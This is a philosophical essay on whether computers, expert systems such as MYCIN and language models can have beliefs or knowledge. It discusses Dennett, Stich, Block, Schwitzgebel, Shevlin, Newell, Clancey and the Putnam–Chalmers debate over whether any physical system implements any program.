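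Dennett extends his argument from patterns of dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. This rule produces shapes that move across the grid and shapes that destroy others, and mathematicians have proved that one can build a general-purpose computer out of them, which could play chess. Predicting what happens next from the rule alone would mean tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised that the cells were playing chess could look for a good move instead, which would take far less work, though the prediction might fail if, for instance, a stray shape drifted in and broke the machine.

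If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that they will duck, because they see the brick and don't want it to hit them. Nobody could predict this by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if attributing them captures a pattern like this in its behavior.

This position differs from plain instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are merely useful fictions. Dennett's early writings came close to that view, and Stich quotes a passage that calls beliefs "idealized fictions". In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which are not physical parts of an object but still help us describe real forces. He also contrasts belief with astrology, which has its own elaborate system of patterns. People have got rich by selling astrological patterns to others, but not by betting on them.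 People who bet on what others will do, given their beliefs and desires, do much better than chance. A theory that treats both systems as merely popular ways of talking cannot explain this difference.

Dennett also rejects Jerry Fodor's demand that the pattern in behaviour come from a matching pattern in the brain, with beliefs written in something like a language. He uses a second set of pictures to show that orderly behaviour can have a disorderly cause. Their bars look much like those in the first set, but the program that made them had no rule about ten black and ten white dots. It scattered dots more densely in some places than in others and then repeatedly sharpened the contrast. Similarly, a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics although the bird contains no statement of them. Dennett leaves open whether Fodor is right about brains, but thinks that Fodor asks for more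 than the evidence supports and that beliefs would be real enough even if Fodor were wrong.

Dennett is less confident than McCarthy that good interpretations will agree. In his example, Brown and Jones each predict what a woman called Ella will do, using different accounts of her beliefs and desires. The accounts mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions, even about whether she will take her own life. Each account occasionally fails, on different occasions from the other, but over many years both do equally well. Each man treats his own failures as noise. Dennett accepts that there may then be no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs, and that the choice between them would be "up to the observer".

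Donald Davidson, whose views are otherwise close to Dennett's, compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison doesn't fit Dennett's example, because Brown's account is not a translation of Jones's. Suppose a language model recommends screening a patient for kidney disease but declines a bet that the same probability should make attractive. One doctor might say it believes the disease is likely and is averse to gambling, while another might say it thinks the disease is unlikely and is overcautious about health. If neither description predicted the model's later answers better, Dennett would leave the choice to the doctors. On this view, belief is observer-relative only where good interpretations disagree, and a description that needed a new ad hoc explanation for every answer would be wrong no matter who preferred it.

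In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy suggested that Dennett's justification may be "overly pragmatist". He wanted more analysis of how machines and people physically represent beliefs, and he thought that Dennett expected too complete a set of beliefs and desires. He wrote that excluding thermostats from the things that have beliefs, to satisfy sceptics, would be like starting the number system at 2.

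### Stich's objections

About a decade before *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Stephen Stich criticized Dennett's view, largely for its assumption of rationality. From the intentional stance, we predict that a system will believe and do what it ought to, given its situation. But people often don't. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, Stich concludes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. This ordinary explanation in terms of beliefs would make no sense if having beliefs required perfect rationality.

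Dennett could allow for imperfect reasoners by describing the mistakes that each one makes. He was uneasy about this, and compared a theory with a fixed allowance for error to a rule that a game of chess may contain a certain number of illegal moves. Stich thinks that allowing for mistakes is better than insisting on perfect rationality, but he would rather drop the ideal of rationality. Evolution does not justify that ideal, since false beliefs can be useful. An animal that falls ill after a meal and then avoids all similar food will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but may live longer as a result.

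*Real Patterns* treats errors as noise, which helps only partly. This explains how a pattern can persist despite the boy's mistake, but his mistakes also follow a pattern. We can predict that he will get harder sums wrong more often, and a good interpretation should include that.

Stich also objects to ignoring how a system works internally. Dennett had conceded that we might stop regarding some people as believers if we found that Martians were controlling them remotely. Yet their behaviour would be as predictable as before, so if predictability were enough for belief, the discovery should make no difference. Stich concludes that our ordinary concept of belief includes some assumption about what causes behaviour.

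In his own account, when we say that someone believes something, we mean that the person is in an internal state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it sincerely. We compare others with ourselves rather than with an ideal, which is why familiar mistakes don't stop us from attributing a belief, while very strange ones make us doubt that the person has it. How similar the states must be depends on the conversation. If a man shoots a Frenchman's enemy in Trafalgar Square and someone else reads about it in a newspaper, their states of mind will differ in countless ways, but for most purposes we can say that both believe a murder took place.

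On Stich's account, a belief is an internal state that helps cause behaviour, and a machine with a belief is in that state no matter who describes it. But which words correctly describe the state depends partly on how closely the machine's inferences resemble the speaker's. A machine that reasoned very differently from us might have states for which we have no suitable words.

### A machine that looks up its answers

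In 1981, Ned Block described a more extreme case than the Martian puppets. Suppose that programmers store every sensible conversation up to a certain length in a table. Whenever someone types a sentence, a machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the reply stored beside it, without working anything out. Nobody will ever build this machine, because the table would be too large. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10³⁰⁰ sequences of a hundred words, and even the small fraction that are sensible would far outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But if the machine existed, it would talk exactly like a person with beliefs, and Block held that all the intelligence it displayed would belong to its programmers.

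The machine seems to pass Dennett's test, because its replies contain the same patterns as a person's. It could also pass McCarthy's, because its internal state is its place in the table, and a map from places to beliefs could satisfy every criterion on his list.

An interpretationist can accept that the machine has beliefs and add that our reactions to impossible objects are a poor guide, or can require something more than a good interpretation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, report the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism. On the pure version, a system has the beliefs we can interpret it as having, while the supplemented version adds further conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention thermometers as a reason to add conditions. On their reading, Dennett avoids giving thermometers beliefs by requiring that attributions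 explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

That requirement does not exclude the lookup table, because searching its 10³⁰⁰ entries to predict a reply is hopeless, while guessing what a sensible person would say is easy. To exclude it, we need a condition on how the machine produces its answers. One possible condition is that the same stored information must contribute to many answers, so that changing it changes them all. The lookup table fails this condition, because someone could alter the entry that gives Paris as the capital of France without changing thousands of other replies that take this for granted.

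Whether a system reuses information in this way is a fact about its inner workings, so an interpretationist who adds such a condition moves closer to representationalism. Unlike Block's lookup table, a language model must reuse information to some extent, because even a trillion weights could not hold a separate reply to every possible conversation. Reading the model's answers is not enough to determine how much it reuses, or whether it does so in a way that resembles belief.

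### Interpreting language models

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that having a belief doesn't require any particular inner workings. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, think and feel in certain ways, no matter which parts of the brain are responsible. Similarly, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be inclined to call them hideous, avoid wearing them, recoil at the sight of them, and so on.

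Schwitzgebel supports this by considering what we use the word "belief" for. Suppose that Trina and Jordan behave, reason and feel alike about dungarees, but scientists find that their minds work differently internally and decide that only Trina "believes" that dungarees are hideous. We would still need a word for what the two have in common, because we would rely on it to choose a birthday present for either of them. We would soon use the new word more often than "believe". He concludes that this shared condition is what we meant, or should have meant, by belief.

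The argument works well for birthday presents but less well for testing a machine that could behave differently in a situation nobody has tried. Schwitzgebel can agree that this situation matters, because he counts potential behaviour as part of the surface, but an observer may have to look inside the machine to find out what it would do.

Schwitzgebel also counts conscious feelings as part of the surface, so a machine without any would be at most an in-between case of a believer. Because he expects disagreement about machine consciousness to last, he introduces the term "belief*" for the same pattern without the feelings. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer, relies on it when answering related questions, rarely contradicts it, draws straightforward conclusions from it, and keeps to it unless given new evidence. These conditions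 resemble McCarthy's, but they apply to one belief at a time.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed iron as number 26, and finally gave the correct answer, cobalt. Schwitzgebel judged that models of that time had beliefs* about widely known facts, such as the capital of France, but not about matters on which their answers wavered. His method still applies to newer models, with each model and each fact judged separately. He expects many borderline cases, in which attributing a belief* need only be good enough for the purpose at hand.

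Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider language agents, which combine a language model with files that record what the agent has observed and what it wants. Their main example comes from a 2023 experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in which such agents lived in a simulated village called Smallville. One agent began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do, and planned the party accordingly. Without that goal, little connects its many conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent has beliefs and desires according to both interpretationism and theories that define belief by tendencies to act and reason.

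More surprisingly, they think it also satisfies Fodor's demands, because the agent's files contain sentences that are true or false and help cause what the agent does. Whether people have a language of thought is disputed, but in these agents the language is English, which anyone can read.

This argument has a gap. A sentence in a file certainly has derived content, but Fodor requires content that does not depend on readers. Theories of information and function try to explain whether the agent's use of the file gives the sentence such content. The example also shows why it matters which thing has the belief. One language model, GPT-3.5, produced the behaviour of every resident, but the residents knew and wanted different things. If anything in Smallville wanted to hold a party, it was one agent together with its files, not the model they all shared. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge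 that the agents might not count as having beliefs under theories that define belief by the details of human psychology.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that when a system appears to have beliefs, we should accept that it does unless we find a reason not to. They begin with a case from Stevan Harnad. If you had written to a pen-pal all your life, you would have no doubt that the pen-pal had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to change your view just because you learned that it was a machine.

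One possible reason is that the system's abilities are fragile. A tutor may think that a student understands arithmetic until the student does no better than chance on another teacher's tests. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that such failures count as evidence, but only if a lack of understanding explains them best. Earlier language models often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". These models receive text in chunks of several letters, so the mistake may be more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also overlook things. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's.

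These explanations are convincing only if they predict something. The explanation about chunks implies that models should struggle with spelling but not with arithmetic problems of similar difficulty, which researchers can check. An interpreter who invented a new excuse for each failure could defend any attribution, just as a codebreaker who can choose a long enough key can read any message into a text.

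Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, because we can understand these states in undemanding terms. They think we should be much more careful about attributing consciousness. A follower of Fodor would object that belief is demanding.

Henry Shevlin, a contributor to that paper, takes up this objection in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026). He distinguishes "shallow" concepts, which apply to anything that functions in the right way, from "deep" ones, which also require a particular mechanism. Nausea is deep because it involves specific processes in the body. He suggests that belief is fairly shallow. If we met aliens with biology so unlike ours that they had no hunger or pain, we would still need to speak of their beliefs and desires to make sense of what they did.

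Shevlin does not claim that this refutes Fodor. He thinks the answer depends partly on what we are investigating. Vertebrate eyes and many insect eyes detect light with different types of cell. A biologist studying vertebrate vision will treat the vertebrate type as essential, but one studying animal vision in general will not. Similarly, if we are studying belief as it works in humans, language models probably lack it, but the question is still open if we are studying what human beliefs share with the states of a language model that lead people to speak of belief.

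Shevlin also considers the proposal that language models only play characters, as an actor might play a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. This explains why a model may claim to have a body. In one test, an instance of Claude running a small shop said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. But an actor has beliefs and intentions of their own, which explain the performance. If a model has none, something else has to explain how it takes in new information, uses it, and keeps to a goal. Shevlin thinks training on human text can explain this for early models, whose voices and aims kept shifting, but less easily for models that search the web, examine images and cooperate with one another.

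Shevlin himself proposes that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with states that resemble beliefs and desires to some degree. Human beliefs already vary widely. Some religious convictions last a lifetime and are full of emotion, while a belief about where you left your glasses disappears as soon as you find them. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often fail to ask where the real relative has gone. Shevlin therefore suggests replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system has beliefs with several scales, such as how far a state responds to evidence, how widely the system uses it in reasoning, and how much emotion it carries. A belief that a model forms during a conversation might score high on use in reasoning but low on permanence, because it often disappears when the conversation ends.

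This also lets him answer the worry that chess computers would count as believers. Their states guide behaviour, but only within one game, whereas a language model can combine information from almost any subject. The thermostat would score lower still. Where belief begins on these scales is partly up to us, but we can be wrong about how a particular system scores.

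## The dispute over what expert systems know

The researchers Allen Newell and William Clancey both denied that the rules stored in an expert system were its knowledge, but they disagreed about what was. If any machine simply contains knowledge, the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s should, because their builders wrote in by hand whatever the program was supposed to know. People could point to the line where a programmer had entered a particular fact, which nobody can do with a language model.

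### MYCIN

MYCIN was a Stanford University program that advised doctors on which drugs to give patients with bacterial infections. Its builders explain in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* that an expert system should solve complex problems as well as an expert does, be understandable, and accept new knowledge easily. MYCIN had two main parts. The knowledge base consisted mostly of rules of the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence for C". The inference engine was a general procedure for applying the rules.

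MYCIN usually worked backwards. To find out whether C was true, it searched for a rule that concluded C, such as "if B, then C", and then for one that concluded B, such as "if A, then B". When no rule could supply a fact, it prompted the doctor for it. It could also show the line of reasoning behind its advice.

The medical content came from two Stanford specialists, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, turned what they told him into rules and showed them at each meeting what followed from those rules. People soon called this kind of work knowledge engineering.

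Babylonian tablets catalogued by about 650 BC contain thousands of rules like MYCIN's, including medical ones. According to one rule, a man who accidentally treads on a lizard and kills it will defeat his opponent. A clay tablet knows nothing, so if MYCIN knew any medicine, it cannot have been merely because it contained rules. MYCIN's builders were also cautious about the word "know". They described the knowledge base as the facts and associations that the program "knows", in quotation marks.

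### Newell's knowledge level

AI researchers of the time used "representation" almost technically, for data structures and the operations on them, but they used "knowledge" loosely, for whatever a representation has. Newell (1980) set out to define knowledge in *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

Engineers describe the same computer at several levels. It contains voltages and currents at the circuit level, bits at the logic level and, at the symbol level, the expressions that a program manipulates. Each level has its own medium, components and laws of behaviour. Engineers can build each level out of the one below, but programmers can work without thinking about voltages.

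Newell proposed one more level, directly above the program. At this level, the system is an agent with goals, knowledge and possible actions. The level's medium is knowledge, and its law of behaviour is the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell then defined knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle. The definition specifies what knowledge does but not what it is made of, and it does not require knowledge to be true. Newell remarked that AI researchers treat all knowledge as liable to error, and that philosophers would call it belief.

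Newell illustrated this with a diagram of an observer and an agent. If the agent is MYCIN and the observer is a doctor, the doctor ascribes to MYCIN the knowledge that a certain bacterium resists penicillin and the goal of recommending a drug that works. From these, the doctor predicts that MYCIN will not recommend penicillin. MYCIN contains a symbol system, made up of rules and the procedures that apply them, which produces the recommendation. In Newell's view, the doctor has another symbol system, which can work out what anyone with that knowledge and that goal would do. The doctor needs no theory of how MYCIN operates, only the ability to imagine being in its place. Newell wrote that the two systems together run "without there being any physical structure that is the knowledge".

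Newell denies that the rules are the knowledge, and his reason is clearest in chess. A position is a finite arrangement of pieces, but there is no obvious end to what a good player can find out from it, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook were gone. A program works out the answers when it needs them instead of storing them all, and an observer who doesn't know how it works can't say in advance where the list will stop. Written out in full, the knowledge would be an infinite table. At the symbol level, knowledge therefore corresponds to a data structure plus the processes that extract things from it, and the Babylonian tablet has only the data structure.

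### What the level leaves out

Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete, and illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king discovers that his daughter has a lover and makes the man choose between two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other a beautiful woman whom he must marry. The princess finds out which is which and signals him to open one. The story ends without revealing whether she sent him to his death or to marry her rival. We could not predict her choice even from a complete list of what she knows and wants, because her goals conflict and the principle of rationality doesn't determine which should take priority. Any explanation of her choice lies below the knowledge level.

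The knowledge level also fails in more ordinary cases. By Newell's definition, someone who knows a set of axioms knows everything that follows from them, but a student who learned the axioms an hour ago does not. The knowledge level is also bad at predicting whether a person will remember a telephone number, though it is good at predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house. Newell thought such a rough approximation was acceptable because a symbol-level description can correct it.

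Newell also looked at how programmers talk. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, so a program that is winning may move its rook back and forth until its opponent claims a draw. A programmer might say that it "can't avoid the tie, because it doesn't know about repetition of positions". Newell took this to mean that the program's current procedures, however long they ran on its current data, would not lead it to choose a move that avoids the draw. If someone rearranged the procedures and the program then avoided the draw, the missing knowledge had probably come from that person.

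On this reading the remark can be false. If the program finds the right move when given an extra hour, it had the knowledge and lacked the time. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, used this idea to define a program's knowledge as whatever it would act on if it had unlimited computing power. One of his examples is a program that decides whether one object can safely rest on another. At first it constructs a long proof for each pair. Later it learns a much faster shortcut, such as comparing volume multiplied by density. By Dietterich's definition it has gained no knowledge, since with enough time it would have given the same answers before.

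The definition is so broad that a short program searching every continuation to the end of the game would know the best move in every chess position, even though the search would take too long for it ever to play one. For a program in actual use, there is often no practical difference between not knowing something and being unable to work it out in time. Newell's reading helps mainly when someone has to decide whether to add information or buy a faster computer.

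### Whether the level is real

Newell insisted that the knowledge level exists "as much as anything exists" and does not depend on the observer, though his definition might suit someone who thinks that knowledge is only a manner of speaking. He defined knowledge as what we can ascribe to a system, and on this definition no physical thing is the knowledge.

Newell argued that we can always ignore an object's appearance and consider only its mass, because every object has a mass. But we can't describe just any electronic circuit as processing bits, because in most tangles of wire the voltages don't fall into two separate ranges that obey any laws of logic. Finding that a circuit does have such a description is therefore a discovery about the circuit. Newell held that, similarly, only some systems have a description at the knowledge level. He considered it a scientific hypothesis that any such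 systems exist, and said it might turn out to be anything from slightly askew to dead wrong.

Newell also distinguished his view from Dennett's in this way. He thought they were both trying to characterise exactly the same class of systems and gave rationality the same role. But Dennett's version did not mention knowledge, offered no technical account of how a program produces the behaviour, and made the levels depend on whoever adopts the stance. Newell was discussing Dennett's work of the 1970s. Their views were much closer after Dennett argued in 1991 that patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them.

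Dietterich's paper contains a difficulty for the argument, though he doesn't present it as one. To find out what a system knows, an observer applies the principle of rationality in reverse, looking for knowledge and goals that would make its past behaviour rational. Dietterich points out that this always succeeds after the fact. His example is Garfield, the cartoon cat, who opens a refrigerator and eats everything in it. Garfield may be hungry and know that the refrigerator contains food, he may want to weigh as much as possible, or he may think the refrigerator will explode unless someone eats what is inside. If fitting past behaviour were enough, every system would have a knowledge level, and Newell's claim to have discovered something would fail.

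What a system knows can still be a fact about the system, rather than a matter of viewpoint, if the knowledge we ascribe to it must also predict its behavior. If Garfield is hungry, he will cross the room for a plate of lasagna, but if he fears an explosion, he has no reason to. Dietterich says that observers use their own knowledge to choose among possible ascriptions by plausibility, so the observer does play a part. But a doctor also uses prior knowledge to decide which disease to test for first, and this doesn't make the disease a matter of viewpoint. Only a few systems will keep behaving as we would expect from the knowledge we ascribed to them, and we have to find out which ones.

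Few of the people who took up Newell's idea of a knowledge level cared whether the level was real. In *The Knowledge Level*, a review of the idea's first twenty years, Basden (2001) counted 328 citations of Newell's paper, most of them more than a decade after it appeared. Most authors cited it to justify discussing what a program knows separately from how it is coded. Basden found hardly any discussion of Newell's claim that the level is real, and one colleague dismissed the scheme as "too essentialist for me!" In a late retrospective, Newell complained that nobody had been intrigued by the proposition that the knowledge level "was not invented".

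Basden defends the claim but thinks the incompleteness damages it, because a proper level should not have gaps that another level must fill. He also says that whoever describes a system has to add meaning at each step up from one level to the next. The bits 01100001, for example, can stand for the letter *a* or the number 97. This resembles Searle's argument that symbols exist only for observers. But Newell had counted both a data structure and the procedures that use it as part of a representation. A program that uses the bits to draw a character from a font is treating them as a letter, and one that adds them to a bank balance is treating them as a number. The program therefore removes much of the ambiguity in the bits.

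### Clancey's reinterpretation

Clancey, who had spent years working on MYCIN and its successors, begins *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989) by stating that "knowledge is not a substance that can be stored". He objected to the phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", which knowledge engineers used for the difficulty of getting rules out of experts. The phrase implies that the rules already exist in the expert's head and only need to be extracted. Clancey thought that the expert and the engineer were instead building a model of diseases, often for the first time, and that they should judge it, like any model, by whether it suits its purpose. For a medical program, that means checking that the diagnosis both names the right disease and accounts for the symptoms that need explaining.

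His main example is tennis elbow. The injury results from a pattern of play over a long time, so nobody can explain it by examining only the player's arm, or only the racket and the court. Computers can fail in a similar way. In a favourite story at Stanford, a machine crashed every autumn when the first October rains soaked the telephone lines to Santa Cruz. The noise on the lines reached the computer as a flood of interrupt signals, so replacing its circuit boards would not have helped.

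Clancey thinks that when we say a doctor knows how to diagnose an infection, we are summarising how the doctor deals with patients, laboratories and colleagues over many cases. He writes that such descriptions of knowledge "characterize the total system of agent plus environment" and are relative to the observer's point of view.

Clancey then reinterprets the stranger sentences in Newell's address. Newell had written that knowledge can "only be created dynamically in time". He was describing the agent, which can't store an infinite table and so has to generate the entries it needs. Clancey takes the sentence to mean that the observer generates the knowledge while trying to make sense of the agent. Newell also preferred not to call a body of knowledge a memory, because a memory has a capacity and a way of retrieving things, and the knowledge level ignores both. For Clancey, this means that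 intelligent behaviour doesn't come from hidden stored representations at all. Newell believed that at the symbol level it does come from data structures and the procedures that work on them.

Clancey's reading fits better with another of Newell's statements, that one way to view the knowledge level is as an attempt to predict an agent from information outside it. We do predict people largely from surroundings that we can see for ourselves. Clancey labels all of these readings as his own reinterpretations. Taken together, they mean that the observer produces the knowledge rather than the agent.

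### From the environment to the observer

If knowledge is like tennis elbow, it depends partly on the agent's environment but not on anyone's point of view. A player with no doctor and no word for the injury would still have a sore arm, and would still make it worse by playing. The Stanford computer crashed in October whether or not anyone had connected the crashes with the rain. Both conditions are relational but observer-independent, like the toxicity of chocolate to dogs.

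Clancey's other comparison may have made the step look easier than it is. He borrows it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who warned against looking for a university among the members of its colleges. A university isn't located in any one of its parts, and it exists only because people recognise it as a university. Tennis elbow isn't located in any one part either, but it exists whether or not anyone recognises it.

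A companion paper, Clancey's *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling* (1989), discusses Stanley Rosenschein, who designed robots by specifying how their internal states should correspond to conditions outside them. For example, a circuit might be on only when there is a wall ahead. Rosenschein treated this correspondence as an objective fact. Clancey objects that the designer states it in words, which designers can always reinterpret. They can, but rewording the description doesn't change whether the circuit is on only when there is a wall ahead. The designer's interests do affect which correspondence gets mentioned, since the same circuit may also track the shadow in front of the wall. Theories of information and function are attempts to settle whether the robot's state is about the wall or the shadow. Newell admitted that his account of the knowledge level assumes aboutness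 and doesn't explain it.

Clancey's argument is stronger when applied to AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen that drew people standing in gardens. Viewers saw depth in the drawings, but AARON had no plan of the finished picture. The depth emerged from simple rules about the flat page, such as finding enough empty space for the next figure. Anyone who said AARON had laid out a garden in three dimensions would have been describing the picture, not the program. Clancey is right to warn that observers easily make this mistake. But Cohen could show that it was a mistake by explaining how the program worked. If knowledge were relative to the observer in the way Clancey's stronger sentences suggest, the viewer would merely have had a different point of view.

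Those sentences may also lead to a regress. If an agent has knowledge only because an observer ascribes it, the observer, who must know something to ascribe it, needs another observer. Newell avoids this problem because his observer, like any other agent, has knowledge whether or not anyone ascribes it. Clancey can avoid it too, because near the end of his paper he distinguishes knowledge as a capacity of the agent from an observer's representations of that capacity. A person's ability to swim doesn't depend on who describes it, though it can be described in many ways for different purposes. If Clancey's relativity applies to the descriptions and Newell's realism to the capacity, they can both be right.

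### Rules that people wrote

Clancey's warnings apply especially well to hand-written programs, because their rules contain English words. Dietterich mentions a trap that Drew McDermott called the "pretend it's English" problem. If an engineer replaced the word FEVER with X17 throughout a rule base, and changed it back only on the doctor's screen, the program would give exactly the same advice. The word FEVER records what the engineer had in mind, and it can make readers think the program knows more about fever than it does.

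An expert system might have a rule that excludes the antibiotic tetracycline for young children. A doctor knows the rule exists because the drug can permanently stain growing teeth, and can therefore judge when the risk is worth taking. A program can't derive any fact about teeth from the rule, however much processing it does. So by Newell's own reading of the chess remark, a program with this rule and nothing else on the subject knows that it should not recommend the drug but doesn't know why. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* makes the general point that MYCIN's rules were a condensed form of models of disease, and that only those deeper models could justify them.

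Clancey also notes that when a person answers a program's questions, the person's interpretation becomes part of the link between the program and the world. MYCIN's only contact with a patient was through a doctor, who interpreted its questions and typed the answers. The connection between its symbols and a particular patient therefore depended on human interpretation far more than it would for the states of a robot with its own sensors.

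Newell is right that the rules have effects regardless of who is observing. Dietterich describes a session with Prolog, a programming language that draws conclusions from stored statements. A user enters the statements that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. The program can then derive that Socrates is mortal, but it can't derive that Homer is mortal until someone adds that Homer is a man. Before that addition, it would have been false from any viewpoint to say the program knew Homer was mortal. Likewise, removing a rule that mattered from MYCIN would have changed its advice on the next patient.

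### Knowledge that nobody wrote

A trained network has no rules to read. Dietterich examined an earlier, simpler case of this problem, Ross Quinlan's program ID3, which learns categories from examples. In his scenario, someone shows ID3 a small red square labeled pretty. The program then classifies everything as pretty, including a large black circle. When the person adds a large black square labeled ugly, ID3 forms the rule that red things are pretty and black things are ugly, so it reclassifies the circle as ugly. A rule based on size would have fit the two examples equally well.

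Dietterich concludes that nobody can predict from the knowledge level which rule the program will adopt. What the program has been told doesn't imply the rule, so the principle of rationality can't be used to predict it. The prediction requires knowing how ID3 works, and in particular that it is biased toward the smallest set of tests that fits the examples. The same reasoning applies to neural networks, whose training also goes beyond the examples. Their designers choose the data, the shape of the network and the measure of error, but they can't deduce from the examples alone what the network will come to know.

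Once training stops, an observer can again ascribe knowledge to a network and test the predictions that follow. But Newell placed the knowledge level directly above a level of symbols, and a network's weights are numbers that don't individually stand for diseases or drugs. Either networks have no knowledge level in his sense, or something other than a symbol system can support one. The second option seems to change his theory less, since he defines knowledge only in terms of behaviour and rationality.

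His reading of the chess remark also applies to language models, with a complication. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected itself on Schwitzgebel's question about the periodic table, it used only the weights it already had, so Newell would presumably say that it had the knowledge and was slow to use it. But if Schwitzgebel had given it a hint about where iron belongs, part of the knowledge would have come from him, just as part of the chess program's knowledge comes from the programmer who rearranges it. People who test language models with carefully worded prompts always have to watch for whether the prompts supply some of the knowledge.

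One of Clancey's objections was that every program he discussed relied on its designer's ready-made list of what the world contains. This applies less to neural networks. He hoped that researchers working on them would find ways for a machine's memory to embody its interactions with the world instead of describing them. Language models only partly fulfil this hope. No designer gave them a list of categories, but they learned from text in which people had already divided the world into categories.

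The warning about English words applies more strongly to neural networks than to MYCIN, because one could at least ask MYCIN's engineers what a symbol was supposed to mean. A researcher who finds a pattern of activity in a network that appears whenever a text mentions fever will probably label it "fever", and that label may be no better than the one in MYCIN's rules.

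## Mathematical results on how many interpretations a system allows

Labelling a pattern of activity in a network "fever" is informative only if other labels would have been wrong. If we could describe any system as holding any belief, attributions of belief would depend entirely on the observer. Philosophers and mathematicians have tried to work out how many interpretations a system allows. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because they are based on different information about the system.

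### Whether a wall runs every program

Searle claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. Hilary Putnam had published a more careful version of this argument two years earlier. Chalmers (1996) goes through Putnam's version step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

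A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. To show that a rock runs this automaton from 12:00 to 12:07, he argues that the rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Each minute therefore has its own set of physical conditions. We can number these sets 1 to 7 and let A stand for sets 1, 3, 5 and 7, and B for sets 2, 4 and 6. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for an automaton with a billion states, so if having a belief were only a matter of running the right program, the rock would have every belief.

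Chalmers objects that whether a system runs a program depends on what it would have done in other circumstances as well as on what it did. Putnam's mapping matches the rock to only one history of the automaton. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition that the mapping doesn't cover. The automaton may also have rules for states that don't come up in that history, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules.

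Chalmers then shows that Putnam could easily meet this objection. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, which is any part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes each step reliable, and other settings of the dial can stand for the starting points that didn't occur. So every system with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since from any starting point they can go through only one fixed sequence.

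It is harder to interpret a rock as an automaton that responds to input, but a version of the problem remains. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number you type, and a second also always prints 0 but first calculates whether the number is prime. Chalmers shows that if the first machine has a dial and keeps a record of everything anyone has typed, it runs the prime-testing automaton too. Each sequence of inputs leaves a different record, so we can do all the calculating in the mapping, by letting each record stand for whatever state the prime tester would have reached by then.

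To avoid this result, Chalmers requires the automaton's states to have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. A wall almost certainly can't meet this condition, but a computer running WordStar can, because it stores different pieces of information in different places.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same series of states as a program does on one run. Chalmers had said much the same about the rock, so he and Bishop disagree mainly about whether it matters what a system would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers mentions an argument by Tim Maudlin that gives some reason to doubt that this matters for consciousness, since disconnecting an idle part of a system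 should not change what the system is experiencing. But belief has a lot to do with what someone would do. A person who believes that the ice is thin would refuse to walk on it, even if nobody ever suggests doing so.

### Interpretation maps

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when we can treat a machine's states as beliefs. Their machine has a set of possible states, a set of possible inputs, and fixed probabilities for how each input changes its state. To interpret the machine, an observer supplies a model and an interpretation map. The model is an imagined world in which something hidden from the machine produces its inputs. The map works like McCarthy's, except that the beliefs it assigns to the machine's states are probabilities for the hidden thing.

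Bayes' theorem limits which maps the observer can choose. When an input arrives, the machine moves to a new state, and the map must assign to that state the belief that Bayes' theorem gives when the previous belief is updated on the input using the attributed model. This rule applies to every state and to every input that is possible under the attributed belief and model, so it covers what the machine would do as well as what it does.

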